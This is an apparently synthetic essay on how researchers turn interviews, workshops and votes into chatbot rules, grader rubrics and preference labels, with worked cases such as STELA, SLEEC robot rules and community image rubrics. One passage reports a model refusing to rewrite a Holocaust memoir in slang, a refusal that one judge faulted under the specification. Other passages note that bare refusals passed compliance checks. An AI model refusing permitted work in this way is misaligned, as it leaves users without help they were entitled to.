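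Martinez Montes and colleagues accept much of this and still use the tools. They say that models do not make meaning in the sense that reflexive analysis requires, and they would treat a model's codes as proposals from a junior colleague. People would read the interviews first, review the output at each stage and write the final report. Anthropic likewise says that researchers validate and interpret what its interviewer finds. Martinez Montes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who rely on the model may engage less closely with the interviews. To test this, researchers could have half of a group of analysts start from a model's codes and the other half from the transcripts alone, then compare how many sarcastic remarks, contradictions and unexpected topics each half noticed.

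Anthropic argues that AI interviews ease the usual trade-off between depth and volume, and calls its study the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds the claim plausible, and compares the study with an earlier archive of 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide. Scale can particularly help people with minority views. If one person in 100 holds a view, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of missing it, while a sample of 80,000 would include about 800 people who hold it.

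The interviews with those 800 people are useful only if the model correctly identifies what they are saying. Researchers can check this by reading a random sample of transcripts in each language. More interviews also don't correct for bias in who was invited. Everyone in the larger Anthropic study had a Claude account, so the study can't show what people who avoid AI want from it. Randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer could show whether they disclose different things to each.

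Evidence can't settle what researchers owe the people they interview. One woman told Anthropic's interviewer that after her mother died she had no friends or family to confide in. She may not mind whether a person ever reads her account, or she may have spoken because she hoped someone would. Researchers could survey participants to find out how many want a human reader, but they would still have to decide whether they owe participants one.

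## Writing findings as rules in a model specification

A policy writer who turns a theme such as "people want to decide how much they learn, and when" into a rule must decide which situations the rule covers and what counts as following it. Few studies document this step as fully as *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study that turned group discussions into 38 rules for chatbots.

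### From a complaint to a rule

Bergman and colleagues wanted to hear from communities that AI developers rarely consult. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two for each of four communities: African American, Latina/o/x, Southeast Asian and female-identifying. Participants read short dialogues between a user and a chatbot and said what they thought of the chatbot's answers, rather than discussing values in the abstract.

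Experts on abusive speech supplied themes for each community, such as hints that Latina/o/x people may be undocumented. A language model then played both parts in hundreds of conversations on each theme, with one side trying to provoke the other into a bad answer. The researchers picked six to ten dialogues per session and favoured borderline cases, because these would show what participants would and wouldn't accept. Participants rated the appropriateness of each answer on a seven-point scale and gave a reason. They then discussed the answers in a 90-minute session and rated them again.

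Two researchers took notes and analysed them separately. Each sorted the participants' remarks into four kinds: what was appropriate, what was inappropriate, what would have been better, and comments on the session itself. They wrote provisional rules from the complaints and the suggested improvements. For example, when a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the rule became "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." The two then compared their lists and kept even the rules that only one had found. Outside experts later checked the wording against what participants had said.

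The participant complained about one answer, but the rule covers every answer to every user. The wording also changed from "mean" to "rude", and a polite answer can still be mean. The reviewers saw the participants' own words, but a grader who has only the rule must work out alone what makes an answer judgemental. Because the rules came from complaints and suggestions, a chatbot could follow all of them and still lack something participants praised.

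More changed when the researchers merged similar rules. Three communities had produced rules about assumptions:

- Latina/o/x: "Chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences"
- Female-identifying: "Chatbot should not make too many assumptions of user or wants of user"
- Southeast Asian: "Chatbot should not assume the user's preferences"

The merged rule forbids the chatbot from assuming any qualities about the user, such as identity, preferences or intentions, "unless explicitly stated". The women's rule was against making too many assumptions, which allows some. A chatbot that answers a Spanish question in Spanish assumes something about the user's preferences, so a strict grader could mark it down under the merged rule.

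### The scholarship dialogue

In a dialogue that Southeast Asian participants reviewed, a user asks what a computer science PhD at Berkeley costs. The chatbot estimates $18,000 a year, plus about $28,000 for housing, food and books. The user says they come from rural Southeast Asia and asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that they would probably be eligible. The user then mentions a computer science degree and five years' work as a software engineer. The chatbot now says they are not eligible, because someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged".

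One participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't "make a determination from [its] vantage point" and to send the user to someone who could. Another said it had jumped to a conclusion from very little information, and that this might change what the user did next. "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat," a participant explained, since cost could matter a lot to a person considering further study. Participants also doubted that a chatbot could give sound advice on topics like financial aid, which depend on personal circumstances, especially for members of a minority.

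The merged rule about assumptions covers part of this. The user never said they were well off, so the chatbot should not have inferred it. But another STELA rule requires specific and practical guidance when a user wants advice, and "I can't tell whether you qualify" follows the first rule while giving the user less of the guidance the second requires. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge such tensions and leave ranking the rules to later work.

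The remark about discouragement is harder to fit into a rule about assumptions, because the rule treats a mistaken "no" and a mistaken "yes" alike. The remark suggests that a mistaken "no" is worse, since a person who hears it may never apply and so never find out that the chatbot was wrong.

### Comparison with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with three lists that developers had written: Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude, DeepMind's rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Meta's for Llama 2. Two of the researchers sorted all the rules into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one, so the 38 STELA rules produced 47 classifications. The table shows the share of each list's classifications that fell into each category.

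| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The community rules put more weight on fairness between groups and on admitting uncertainty, and the developers' rules put more on avoiding harm. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers drew the categories. They filed a STELA rule against prejudice towards racial or religious groups under "impartial", but their definition of "rights-respecting" includes freedom from discrimination, and Claude's principles mention equal treatment. The 0% for Claude therefore doesn't mean that its developers ignored the subject. The choice of dialogues matters too, because people who spend 90 minutes reading borderline remarks about their own community will probably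 say more about bias than people who read about tax returns or recipes.

The shares also count rules rather than people, so after merging, a rule that all four communities wanted counts once, the same as a rule from a single community, such as the Latina/o/x participants' rule against calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

Bergman and colleagues do not report training a model on the 38 rules. They say it is not yet known whether annotators from other backgrounds could apply rules written with community input, or whether those rules reduce harm more than developers' rules do. The study shows that such discussions can produce rules that look usable and come with reasons, but it does not show that a chatbot trained on those rules would treat the scholarship applicant better.

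### Triggers, exceptions and priorities

"Chatbot should not be rude" states what the chatbot must do and nothing else. A grader may also need to know when a rule applies, what suspends it, and which rule wins if two conflict. A fuller rule for the scholarship dialogue might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user asks whether they qualify for financial aid |
| Required conduct | Explain what the answer depends on, and name an office that can decide |
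| Exception | If the user has pasted in the official criteria, compare them with what the user has said |
| Priority | The rule asking for practical guidance never justifies guessing that someone is ineligible |

Robotics engineers have gone furthest in writing rules with explicit exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal language for such rules, called SLEEC rules after the five adjectives in the title. Each rule has the form "when this event happens, then respond in this way, unless this condition holds". A rule can include a time limit, and an exception can have its own response.

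One example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if the person is on the floor. If the person does not assent, however, the robot must not call for four minutes. This exception is meant to respect the person's autonomy. A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the designers used spoken assent as a stand-in.

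Software that checks SLEEC rules can find two faults in this pair. If the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the alarm rule requires a call by the third minute but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. The other, worse fault is that the robot must leave an unconscious person on the floor without calling anyone, because they can't assent.

Calinescu and colleagues repair the fall rule by shortening the ban on calling to one minute and applying it only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for a reply. The responsiveness condition restores what the designers presumably meant. But the shorter ban applies even when there is no fire, so a person who refuses help can now rely on that refusal for only a minute. Giving the alarm rule priority would have solved the conflict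 without weakening the person's refusal in this way, and they do give it priority when they describe how the finished robot should enforce the rules.

If the rule had been "respect the person's wishes about calling for help", the designers might not have noticed either fault until someone fell. A policy writer can get some of the same benefit without special software by writing out the exceptions and looking for cases where two rules require opposite actions. The method only partly carries over to chatbots. A smoke alarm is either sounding or not, but deciding whether an answer is judgemental takes judgement that a consistency checker can't supply. Calinescu and colleagues also accept that nobody can write rules for every circumstance, and that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient. Kirchin's example of the child and the chocolate raised the same problem for lists of criteria.

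### Value cards and moral graphs

Another approach is to record what people pay attention to when they choose, instead of what a model must do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choice that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

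A value card lists several such criteria under a title and a short summary. "Honesty" becomes more than one card, because people who call themselves honest attend to different things. One card includes doubts that the limits of one's methods raise about a claim. Another includes chances for the other person to share what they know.

To collect the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good the slogan protected, or about a time when the participant had lived by that value. About 97% of participants finished with a card, and 85 distinct values remained after the researchers merged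 duplicates.

The researchers then linked the cards in what they call a moral graph. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. In one of the graph's 100 links, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. About 89% of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value hadn't been judged the wisest. However, GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases.

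A card for the scholarship dialogue could keep the concern about discouragement. It might list things for the model to attend to, such as signs that cost will decide whether this person applies, facts about their eligibility that the model lacks, and people who could confirm whether they are eligible. A model could use the same card when someone asks about a visa or a mortgage, which the rule about financial aid doesn't cover. But a card can't forbid anything outright, and it is less useful than a rule for deciding whether a response has failed. The chatbot's "no" clearly breaks the invented rule, while a grader who has only the card must decide how much inattention is too much.

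In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) treat value cards as one example of "thick models of value", which take a position on what counts as a value and how values relate to one another. They object that preference data mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. They also object to specifications in ordinary prose, because instructions such as "be helpful to users" are ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without giving the answers.

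This criticism is fair for a one-line principle, but less so for OpenAI's Model Spec, which Edelman and colleagues also list as unstructured text even though it contains exceptions and worked examples. A value card is also text that a model must interpret. Their comparison describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and the paper adds little independent support for value cards because its core contributors include the three researchers who developed them.

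### Principles chosen by vote

Some groups write specifications by voting, which involves far more people than a focus group can. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), members of the American public proposed and voted on principles, and Anthropic used the result to fine-tune a Claude model. CIP's *Community Models* describes a later version for smaller communities. Members propose statements and vote on one another's, and software groups those who vote alike. A principle enters the constitution only if it has high support in every group, so a bare majority can't impose its view.

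Voting gives a measure of support that STELA's rules lack, but it doesn't record people's reasons. Two people can approve "The AI should be fun", one of the statements from the earlier project, with different chatbots in mind. A principle that matters greatly to a few people may also fail because the rest don't see the need for it.

CIP found that people agreed on broad ideas such as "be fair" before identifying any concrete need. Communities can still produce specific rules when members share an experience that outsiders don't. People returning to society after long prison terms asked for a chatbot that would always put legal counsel ahead of contacting a parole officer. The rule exists because parole agents can learn what people tell therapists employed by parole departments. A model given only the rule might send a user to one of those therapists.

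All three communities in CIP's account finished a constitution, but members made little use of the resulting chatbots. CIP concludes that people can already prompt a personal assistant to suit themselves, and that collective rules matter more where they can't, as in a hospital's triage system.

### Different readings of the same specification

Once a rule is in the specification, its effect depends on how a model or a grader reads it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) OpenAI's full specification and had them judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version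 of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model provided it. The response was acceptable to o3 because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. The specification did not make clear whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy.

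In another case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini, acting as a judge, approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back like a conscientious employee. Claude, also a judge, disapproved, citing an exception that lets users have their own material transformed. Both passages are in the specification, so the judges needed a rule for which one takes priority more than a clearer definition of either.

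No judge was consistently stricter than the others. Claude was harsher about the curriculum but more lenient than o3 about a missing disclaimer in an answer on bank loans. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to differences in interpretation rather than to details a judge missed. They had designed the scenarios to make values conflict, so judges would probably agree more often about everyday requests.

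More recent judges also differ. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) extracted rules from eleven documents, including OpenAI's specification and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and scored several models' compliance from 0 to 1. When two other judges rescored samples of the same responses, one model's score varied by up to 0.216, but the ranking of the models barely changed. The three judges put GPT-4o's violations of hard constraints in OpenAI's own specification at 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5%. *SpecEval* (2025) also found that two judges could differ by more than 0.09 on the same model and specification.

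A stable ranking is useful for choosing between models, but training depends on verdicts about individual responses. Rhodes and Singer report agreement of 64% to 84% on these verdicts, depending on which model wrote the responses. They also found that extracting rules from a document tends to drop the qualifiers, so a judge may count a violation where the original text made an exception. Both researchers work for a company, Confidential Core AI, and one expert annotator made the human checks.

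Courts face the same difficulty with statutes, and they limit it through appeals and established principles of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes equivalents for AI, which are to revise ambiguous rules so that interpreters disagree less and to add instructions to the prompt about how to interpret the rules. Either could make verdicts more consistent, but revision can change what a rule means. Interpreters would probably agree more often about "contains no insults" than about "is not judgemental". But the STELA participant who found an answer "judgmental and mean" may not have noticed any insults in it.

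Judges can also agree and still miss an important difference. Zhang and colleagues gave models a request from a user in danger who asked how to build self-defence tools. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. Every response passed the compliance check, so a reward based on that check would have treated the bare refusals and the more helpful responses as equally good.

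## Writing findings as criteria in a grader rubric

A rubric could have separated the bare refusals in Zhang and colleagues' self-defence example from the more helpful responses, because it splits one broad judgement into several narrow criteria. One criterion might be that the response doesn't explain how to make a firearm, and another that it suggests something lawful the user can do.

### The parts of a rubric

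Besides the criterion itself, a rubric can specify anchors, a weight, a polarity and a scope. An entry for the health chatbot might look like this:

| Part | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Tells the grader what to look for | The response asks how much the user wants to know before it gives survival figures |
| Anchors | Fix what each score means | Met: the response asks and leaves the figures for a later message. Not met: it gives the figures, then asks whether that was too much |
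| Weight | Sets how much the criterion counts | 5 points |
| Polarity | Determines whether a match adds or removes points | Positive. A negative entry might remove 6 points for predicting one person's life expectancy from an average |
| Scope | Limits the cases in which the criterion applies | The user has mentioned a diagnosis and has not asked for figures |

The scope keeps this entry from penalising a direct answer to the brother, who asked for survival figures at once. The anchors help graders score responses that fall in between consistently. Without them, if a response asks how much the user wants to know and then supplies the figures in the next sentence, one grader might give it 5 points and another none.

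HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025 with criteria from physicians, uses a similar format. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each entry as having a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a note of whether the response met the criterion. The criteria include factual accuracy and whether the response tells the user to get medical help when it should. A person or a judge model can apply them, and HealthBench applies them to thousands of conversations.

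Points let a physician weight a missed emergency more heavily than a clumsy sentence, though she still has to put both on one scale. Even when the criteria are neatly formatted, two physicians may disagree on whether a response met one, so developers have to measure agreement separately.

### From workshop remarks to yes-or-no criteria

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) traced workshop remarks through to a judge model's scores. They wanted to measure whether image generators depict culturally important objects appropriately, so they asked people who know the objects what "appropriately" should mean. The workshops helped define the systematized concept in the measurement framework that Wallach and colleagues adapted.

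The 27 participants came from three communities, and each community discussed two objects:

- **Ten blind or low-vision people in the UK.** They discussed the guide cane, which a person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille by touch.
- **Nine people from Tamil Nadu.** Their objects were the Pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the Mridangam, a drum with a head at each end.
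- **Eight people from Kerala.** They discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

In hour-long online workshops, a facilitator presented generated images and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for blind participants. She asked whether each image could represent the object to the general public, and why. Participants then listed the criteria that mattered most to them and gave their reasons.

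The researchers turned the visible features in these remarks into yes-or-no criteria, and grouped the criteria under themes that give the reasons for them. One theme for the guide cane is that a blind person must be able to use it. The criteria under this theme include a straight handle, some white sections and a tip at the bottom. Another theme is that nobody should confuse the cane with objects that mainly sighted people use, which rules out wooden walking sticks. Participants found such mix-ups disappointing as well as misleading, because the images failed to show what is distinctive about blind people's own objects. A grader who sees the theme above the criterion knows at least part of this reason. The researchers included the themes in the judge model's prompt.

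Johnson and colleagues left out features that participants disagreed about or considered less essential. One disputed feature was red reflective tape on a cane. In the workshops, the researchers learned that a red band often signals that the user is deafblind, so whether it is correct may depend on whose cane it is. A scoped criterion could have covered this by applying only when the image is meant to show a deafblind person's cane. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that excluding contested features risks repeating the dominant view.

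The rubric also lost a preference that participants shared. Braille notetakers can have a QWERTY or a braille keyboard, and blind participants consistently preferred to see a braille one, which emphasises touch and fits their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues present this as a good example of what communities contribute beyond facts, but their rubric accepts either keyboard. A yes-or-no criterion can't record that one allowed option is better than another, though a small positive weight for the braille keyboard could have.

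The rubrics don't weight their criteria. An image is "culturally appropriate" only if it meets every criterion, so a Mridangam with an unwanted pattern on its body receives the same 0 as a picture of a different drum. The researchers chose this rule for its simplicity, and readers can still check the separate criteria to see what went wrong. Several criteria are prohibitions, such as "No wooden walking sticks", which makes it easy to confuse meeting a criterion with showing the forbidden feature. One figure caption in the paper uses "met" in both senses.

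When the researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority view for over 80% of the images. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same participants' judgements had shaped the rubrics, as Johnson and colleagues point out, and because many of the images were poor. The Mridangam rubric reached 88% agreement by rejecting all 16 images, of which the participants had accepted two. Participants also disagreed with one another about a third of the images, which limits how closely any single rubric could match them.

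### Criteria that only their author can apply

In a second test, the researchers generated 50 new images of each object. The person who had run the workshops and written the rubric graded them, and so did a colleague who had not worked with the participants. The two graders reached the same final verdict on only 64% of the guide cane images.

Some disagreements came from loose wording. One criterion was that the cane's body "must have sections that are a white color". The colleague took the plural to mean at least two sections, though the author would have accepted one. Other disagreements arose because the author remembered details from participants that the criterion left out. The two graders agreed on only 58% of the images for the criterion that the saree "must not contain heavy embellishments". Participants had accepted woven decoration on the gold border but objected to extra decoration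 on the body of the saree. The colleague didn't know this and rejected any embellishment. An anchor describing an acceptable border would have made the participants' meaning clear.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes a development team that deliberately relied on this kind of memory. The developers drafted criteria, and experts revised them in a shared document. The experts then compared chatbot responses with a judge model's scores and disagreed with some of its rankings. To save time, the team later combined expert rankings with automated scores and the developers' own judgements. The developers reasoned that they had worked with the experts long enough to know how the experts would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but a new team member would have only the document, as the colleague did with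 the saree. Having experts regrade a sample of the developers' verdicts would show how much the document leaves out.

### Criteria from models, experts and lay users

Developers can avoid workshops by asking a language model to write the rubric. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write one for each object. Its saree rubric was close to the participants' version, but it allowed silk, while they insisted on cotton. Its braille notetaker rubric required a screen "for visual feedback", which a blind person can't use. The Mridangam rubric omitted the black circular patch on each drumhead that gives the drum its tone. The guide cane rubric required the red band that participants had disagreed about.

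GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers took only one rubric per object from it, so a rubric from a current model might reflect that a notetaker doesn't need a screen. But more factual knowledge about the devices wouldn't be enough to determine which of two accurately depicted keyboards blind people want the public to see.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from domain experts, lay users and models. Experts drew on specialist knowledge, while lay users focused on what they needed to know and how they wanted it presented, often asking for better formatting or visuals. The models' criteria sometimes matched a theme from one of these groups, but they were often generic and stayed close to what the prompt or the response had stated.

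In the health example, a physician might require the chatbot to explain that survival figures describe past patients as a group. A patient might require it to keep the figures out of the first line, where she can't avoid them. A model given only her question might generate the criterion that the response be accurate and empathetic, which everyone would accept but which would help a grader little.

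Szymanski and colleagues recommend combining the sources in stages. They describe lay users' contributions as having a shorter-term effect than experts'. That seems right for many layout requests, but where a figure appears may determine whether a frightened patient reads the rest of the answer.

The same contrast appears in the reasons graders give. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), specialists in dietetics and mental health explained their rankings with much more specific context than the judge models did. Telling the models to act as experts generally brought their verdicts closer to the specialists'. The models in that study are old, so the gap may have narrowed.

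### How well a judge model applied the rubrics

Johnson and colleagues then gave the community rubrics to GPT-4o as a judge and ran it five times on each of the 300 new images. It reached the same final verdict as the rubric's author on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. The last column below shows the agreement a grader would get by rejecting every image.

| Object | Images the author accepted | Judge agreed with author | Colleague agreed with author | Agreement from rejecting everything |
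|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The judge did better than a grader who always says no only for the guide cane, where it also agreed with the author more often than the colleague did. A grader who always says no would be useless because it would never recognise an acceptable image. The judge recognised 87% of the acceptable sarees but only 22% of the acceptable Pallanguzhi boards. These percentages are based on only six sarees and nine boards, because the generators produced so few images that met every criterion.

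The judge was less accurate on many individual criteria than its final verdicts suggest. The author found the leather straps that tighten the Mridangam's heads in 32% of the images, while the judge found them in 88%. Because a drum needs to fail only one criterion to be inappropriate, the judge could wrongly report straps and still reach the right verdict by failing the drum on another criterion. Its results on individual criteria would therefore mislead a developer deciding what to fix in the image model.

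The judge agreed with the author more than 80% of the time on 44% of the 48 criteria, and less than half the time on 10%. It had particular trouble with shape and arrangement. The judge and author agreed 39% of the time on whether the braille dots formed valid cells, and the judge accepted 66% of the images while the author accepted 10%. This criterion determines whether anyone could read the braille, so dropping it because a model can't apply it would defeat the purpose of the rubric. The judge also had trouble with materials, but this is partly a problem with the criterion, because a person may not be able to tell from a picture whether a drumhead is animal skin.

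High agreement can mislead too. The judge was right 98% of the time about whether a cane had white sections, but every cane in the set had them, so the test didn't show whether the judge would notice a cane without them. On "No deformed canes", agreement was 84%, yet the judge caught only 11% of the canes that the author considered deformed. A test set needs enough failures of each criterion to show whether the judge can find them.

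### Thick evaluations and the problem of scale

Even a perfect judge would report only whether each feature was present. Qadri, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue that thin evaluations alone can't measure something as thick as cultural representation. They call for more interpretive, qualitative methods and ask researchers to reconsider whose expertise counts in an evaluation. They would still use numbers, combining thick and thin evaluations and choosing a method that suits what it is measuring. A thick evaluation of the braille notetaker could show that an image with a QWERTY keyboard is accurate, that blind participants would still prefer the other kind, and why.

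Johnson and colleagues share much of this outlook, but they reply that neither their workshops nor related qualitative methods can cover the thousands of communities whose cultures a general-purpose model may depict. Paying participants isn't the main obstacle, since a large developer could afford the £675,000 needed to pay nine people from each of 1,000 communities at the UK rate of £75 each. But that sum would cover only two objects per community, and each workshop would need a facilitator who knows the culture and can turn the discussion into criteria.

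Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with a rubric drafted by a model, asking a few community members to check it, and holding workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. This check would have flagged the notetaker but probably not the saree, because reviewers would catch a false statement but might not volunteer a preference between two correct ones unless asked. Johnson and colleagues think live discussion helped bring out such preferences, and they leave open how much a quicker method would lose.

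### Samiksha: interviews, then ratings in 11 languages

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tried to use local knowledge at a larger scale. Their project, Samiksha, began with health chatbots in India. They interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations, then paid 15 people to write 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Twenty-three native speakers, some of whom had also written questions, rated three models' answers.

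The researchers had intended to use the interviews to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but the organisations had little time for this, and open conversation produced more. They learned that women in particular may find it easier to ask a chatbot about sensitive matters than to ask their families, so they kept reproductive health as a topic but let writers skip it. They also decided against ideal answers for the final test, partly because many of the questions had no single correct answer. In one of their sample questions, a woman says that her gynaecologist tells her mother everything and that she wants to change doctors without making it awkward.

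The organisations also described what a good answer does. Hamna and colleagues reduced this advice to four criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. Raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to each. Some of the advice survived better than the rest:

| Advice from the organisations | Closest criterion | What the criterion can miss |
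|---|---|---|
| Use accessible language | Clarity and fluency | Little |
| Inform people without overwhelming them | Completeness and conciseness | Who is reading |
| Ask for missing details first | Helpfulness and relevance | A confident guess can look more helpful than a question |
| Be reassuring without prescribing treatment | None | Both the tone and the limit |
| Consider the user's family and social setting | Helpfulness and relevance | Advice that suits only people who can decide alone |

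An answer that only told the woman to find another gynaecologist could meet all four criteria without dealing with her mother. The organisations also disagreed. One favoured reassurance, even if slightly optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. They reported that community health workers preferred short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. The four criteria apply to every reader, but a scope could have kept that last difference by asking for brevity only when the user is a health worker.

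Judge models using the same criteria gave scores that correlated weakly with the human ratings, at about 0.13 for each judge, compared with 0.40 between the two judges. For helpfulness, the judges' correlations with the human ratings were 0.09 and 0.02. The judges gave nearly every answer high marks, which leaves little variation to correlate, but they also overlooked missing information and factual errors that the raters found.

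*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, extended the project to law, finance and education. The researchers consulted 14 organisations and collected 23,785 questions in 11 languages and about 150,000 human assessments. They also rewrote the rubric. In the pilot, raters had usually chosen the top mark, and when they didn't, the researchers often couldn't tell why. The new version lists specific faults for raters to tick, such as "the answer is missing important details". The researchers also replaced the accuracy criterion with one for trust, because non-experts had struggled to judge facts, and added a criterion for whether the answer showed an understanding of the rater's local context.

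The criterion about local context addressed a problem with some models, which answered Indian users' Bengali questions as if the users lived in Bangladesh. These models recommended Bangladeshi payment services or cited Bangladeshi labour law, so their answers could be fluent and complete but useless to the person asking.

The scoring is cruder than the list of faults. An answer gets 3 for content or language if it has no faults, 2 if it has one and 1 if it has more, so a spelling mistake lowers the score as much as being hard to understand. For trust, "I would trust it completely" earns 3, and trusting it only after checking earns 2. A sensible person might check even an excellent answer about medication, and the answer would then get a lower score. Raters in the pilot also recorded spoken reasons for all four criteria, which they found difficult and slow. The larger study asked for spoken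 reasons only for local context, so it collected more ratings but without many of the explanations.

Bhat and colleagues held further workshops with 11 experts from six organisations, who suggested much more specific criteria. The health experts said that when a problem is urgent, a chatbot shouldn't offer yoga or home treatments alongside advice to see a doctor, because people who are afraid of finding out what is wrong may choose the remedy and put off seeing one. This would work well as a negative criterion limited to urgent symptoms. The general rubric lacks it, and a rater might even consider the answer with the extra suggestions more complete. Finance experts wanted the chatbot to find out why a user needs money before giving advice, much as the health organisations had wanted it to ask for missing details.

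Human raters and judge models again disagreed, most clearly about GPT-5. People gave it the lowest average rubric score of the 14 models they rated, while the judge models ranked it first. The judges' highest average mark was for local relevance, which Bhat and colleagues say the judges couldn't meaningfully assess because they had no information about the user's location. For one judge, Sarvam-M, the researchers added examples to the prompt that two people had rated identically. Its ranking of the models moved much closer to the human one, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth.

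Bhat and colleagues suspect that judge models favour GPT-5's writing style, but people seem to have liked its answers too. When raters chose the better of two answers, GPT-5 came a close second overall. It may have lost rubric points for length and jargon, since long answers contain more faults to tick, while raters comparing answers may have forgiven these faults in return for more information. The average rubric scores were also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 3, so small differences could move a model several places in the ranking. Training a model on these rubric scores could therefore produce a different style of answer from training it on the same community's direct choices.

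## Turning judgements into preference labels

Choosing the better of two answers is quicker than ticking a list of faults, but it records less. Suppose a woman who has just received a diagnosis compares two replies from the health chatbot. Reply A asks how much she wants to know, and reply B opens with survival figures. She says, "B is more honest, I suppose, but I'd have shut the laptop. So A." A preference dataset typically stores the prompt and both replies, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. It has no field for her view that B was more honest, or for how close the decision was.

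In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) describe how OpenAI collected judgements for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from 40 contractors screened for their ability to detect and respond to sensitive content. The contractors graded answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. OpenAI then used the ranked answers to train a reward model. Schwerzmann and Campolo see the screening as a first, implicit form of alignment, because labellers had to understand and share the researchers' judgements before they labelled anything.

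### Guidelines that impose one reading or invite many

Annotation guidelines tell labellers what to judge and how. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. Prescriptive guidelines set out one belief for every labeller to apply, while descriptive guidelines ask labellers for their own views, as in a survey.

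Annotators for the health chatbot might work from a prescriptive guideline, such as "Prefer the reply that finds out how much the user wants to know, unless the user has asked for figures," or a descriptive one, such as "Which reply would you rather receive?" The woman who wanted a day before hearing any figures and the brother who wanted them at once could choose the same reply from a pair under the prescriptive guideline but different replies under the descriptive one.

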